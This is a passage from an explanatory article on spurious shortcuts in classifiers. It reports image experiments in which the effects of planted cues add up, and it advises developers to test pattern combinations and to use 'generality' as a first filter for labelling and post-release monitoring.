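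Alavi also trained image networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four planted cues, such as a colored border. Of the statistically significant changes in group accuracy, 97.6% were in the predicted direction. Adding up the effects of single cues on each picture predicted the accuracy of groups with several misleading cues with an $R^2$ of 0.996 (1 would be perfect). This is strong evidence that the effects add up in these networks. It is weaker evidence that one can predict the effects from the training data, because the calculation used effects measured in the trained networks.

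Groups in which every misleading cue had already been fixed lost 8.5 points of accuracy on average after another fix, contrary to the prediction that their accuracy would stay the same. Most of the loss came from fixing the last remaining cue. Without any cues, the networks could classify only about 73% of the animals correctly, so helpful cues had been making up for a weak core feature.

The effect was smaller in photographs of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, some with a watermark. Fixing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% where only the watermark was misleading, and fixing the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% where only the background was misleading. With both fixed, worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 98.2%. These experiments all used images, so it is less certain that the effects of negation words and word overlap would combine as simply in a text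 classifier.

Developers ranking shortcuts should therefore test combinations as well as single patterns. Ten patterns make only 45 pairs, and a developer can postpone testing pairs whose patterns rarely occur together, unless they expect that to change. For each remaining pair, the developer can remove each trigger alone and then both together, and list the pair as one item if the joint effect differs much from the sum of the separate effects. The developer should also measure the remaining patterns again after each fix, because the old ranking may no longer hold.

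Recording the model's probabilities as well as its answers also helps. When Alavi planted eight cues, changing one rarely changed the answer because the other seven outweighed it. Counting changed answers revealed no shortcuts in three of five runs, while measuring changes in the network's output scores revealed all eight cues.

### Generality as a first filter

Generality is still worth computing at the start because, unlike Haraguchi and colleagues' other two tests, it doesn't require correct labels. A developer can therefore compute it for hundreds of patterns on last week's messages just by running the model.

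The best way to decide where to spend a labelling budget is to combine generality with coverage and the base rate. In the shop's reviews, the model gives the pattern's label to about 3,400 more reviews with "excellent" than it would at the base rate, compared with 1,440 for "cheap" and 12 for "sick". Labelling 200 reviews for each of the first two words would show how they differ. For "excellent", the true label rate would be about 95%, close to the generality of 97.8%. For "cheap", it would be about 50%, far below the generality of 78%, so the model must be getting many of these reviews wrong, and an editing test is the next step. "Sick" has so few reviews that someone could read them all in a few minutes.

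The filter should be loose, because keeping only the patterns with the highest generality would have dropped "cheap", the most harmful of the three on current data. A pattern whose generality is below the base rate can still do harm if its true label rate is even lower, so it is worth labelling some inputs for a random sample of the rejected patterns.

Generality is also useful for monitoring a model after release. If a pattern's generality changes while the model stays the same, people are using the trigger in different contexts, and the true label rate measured earlier may be out of date.
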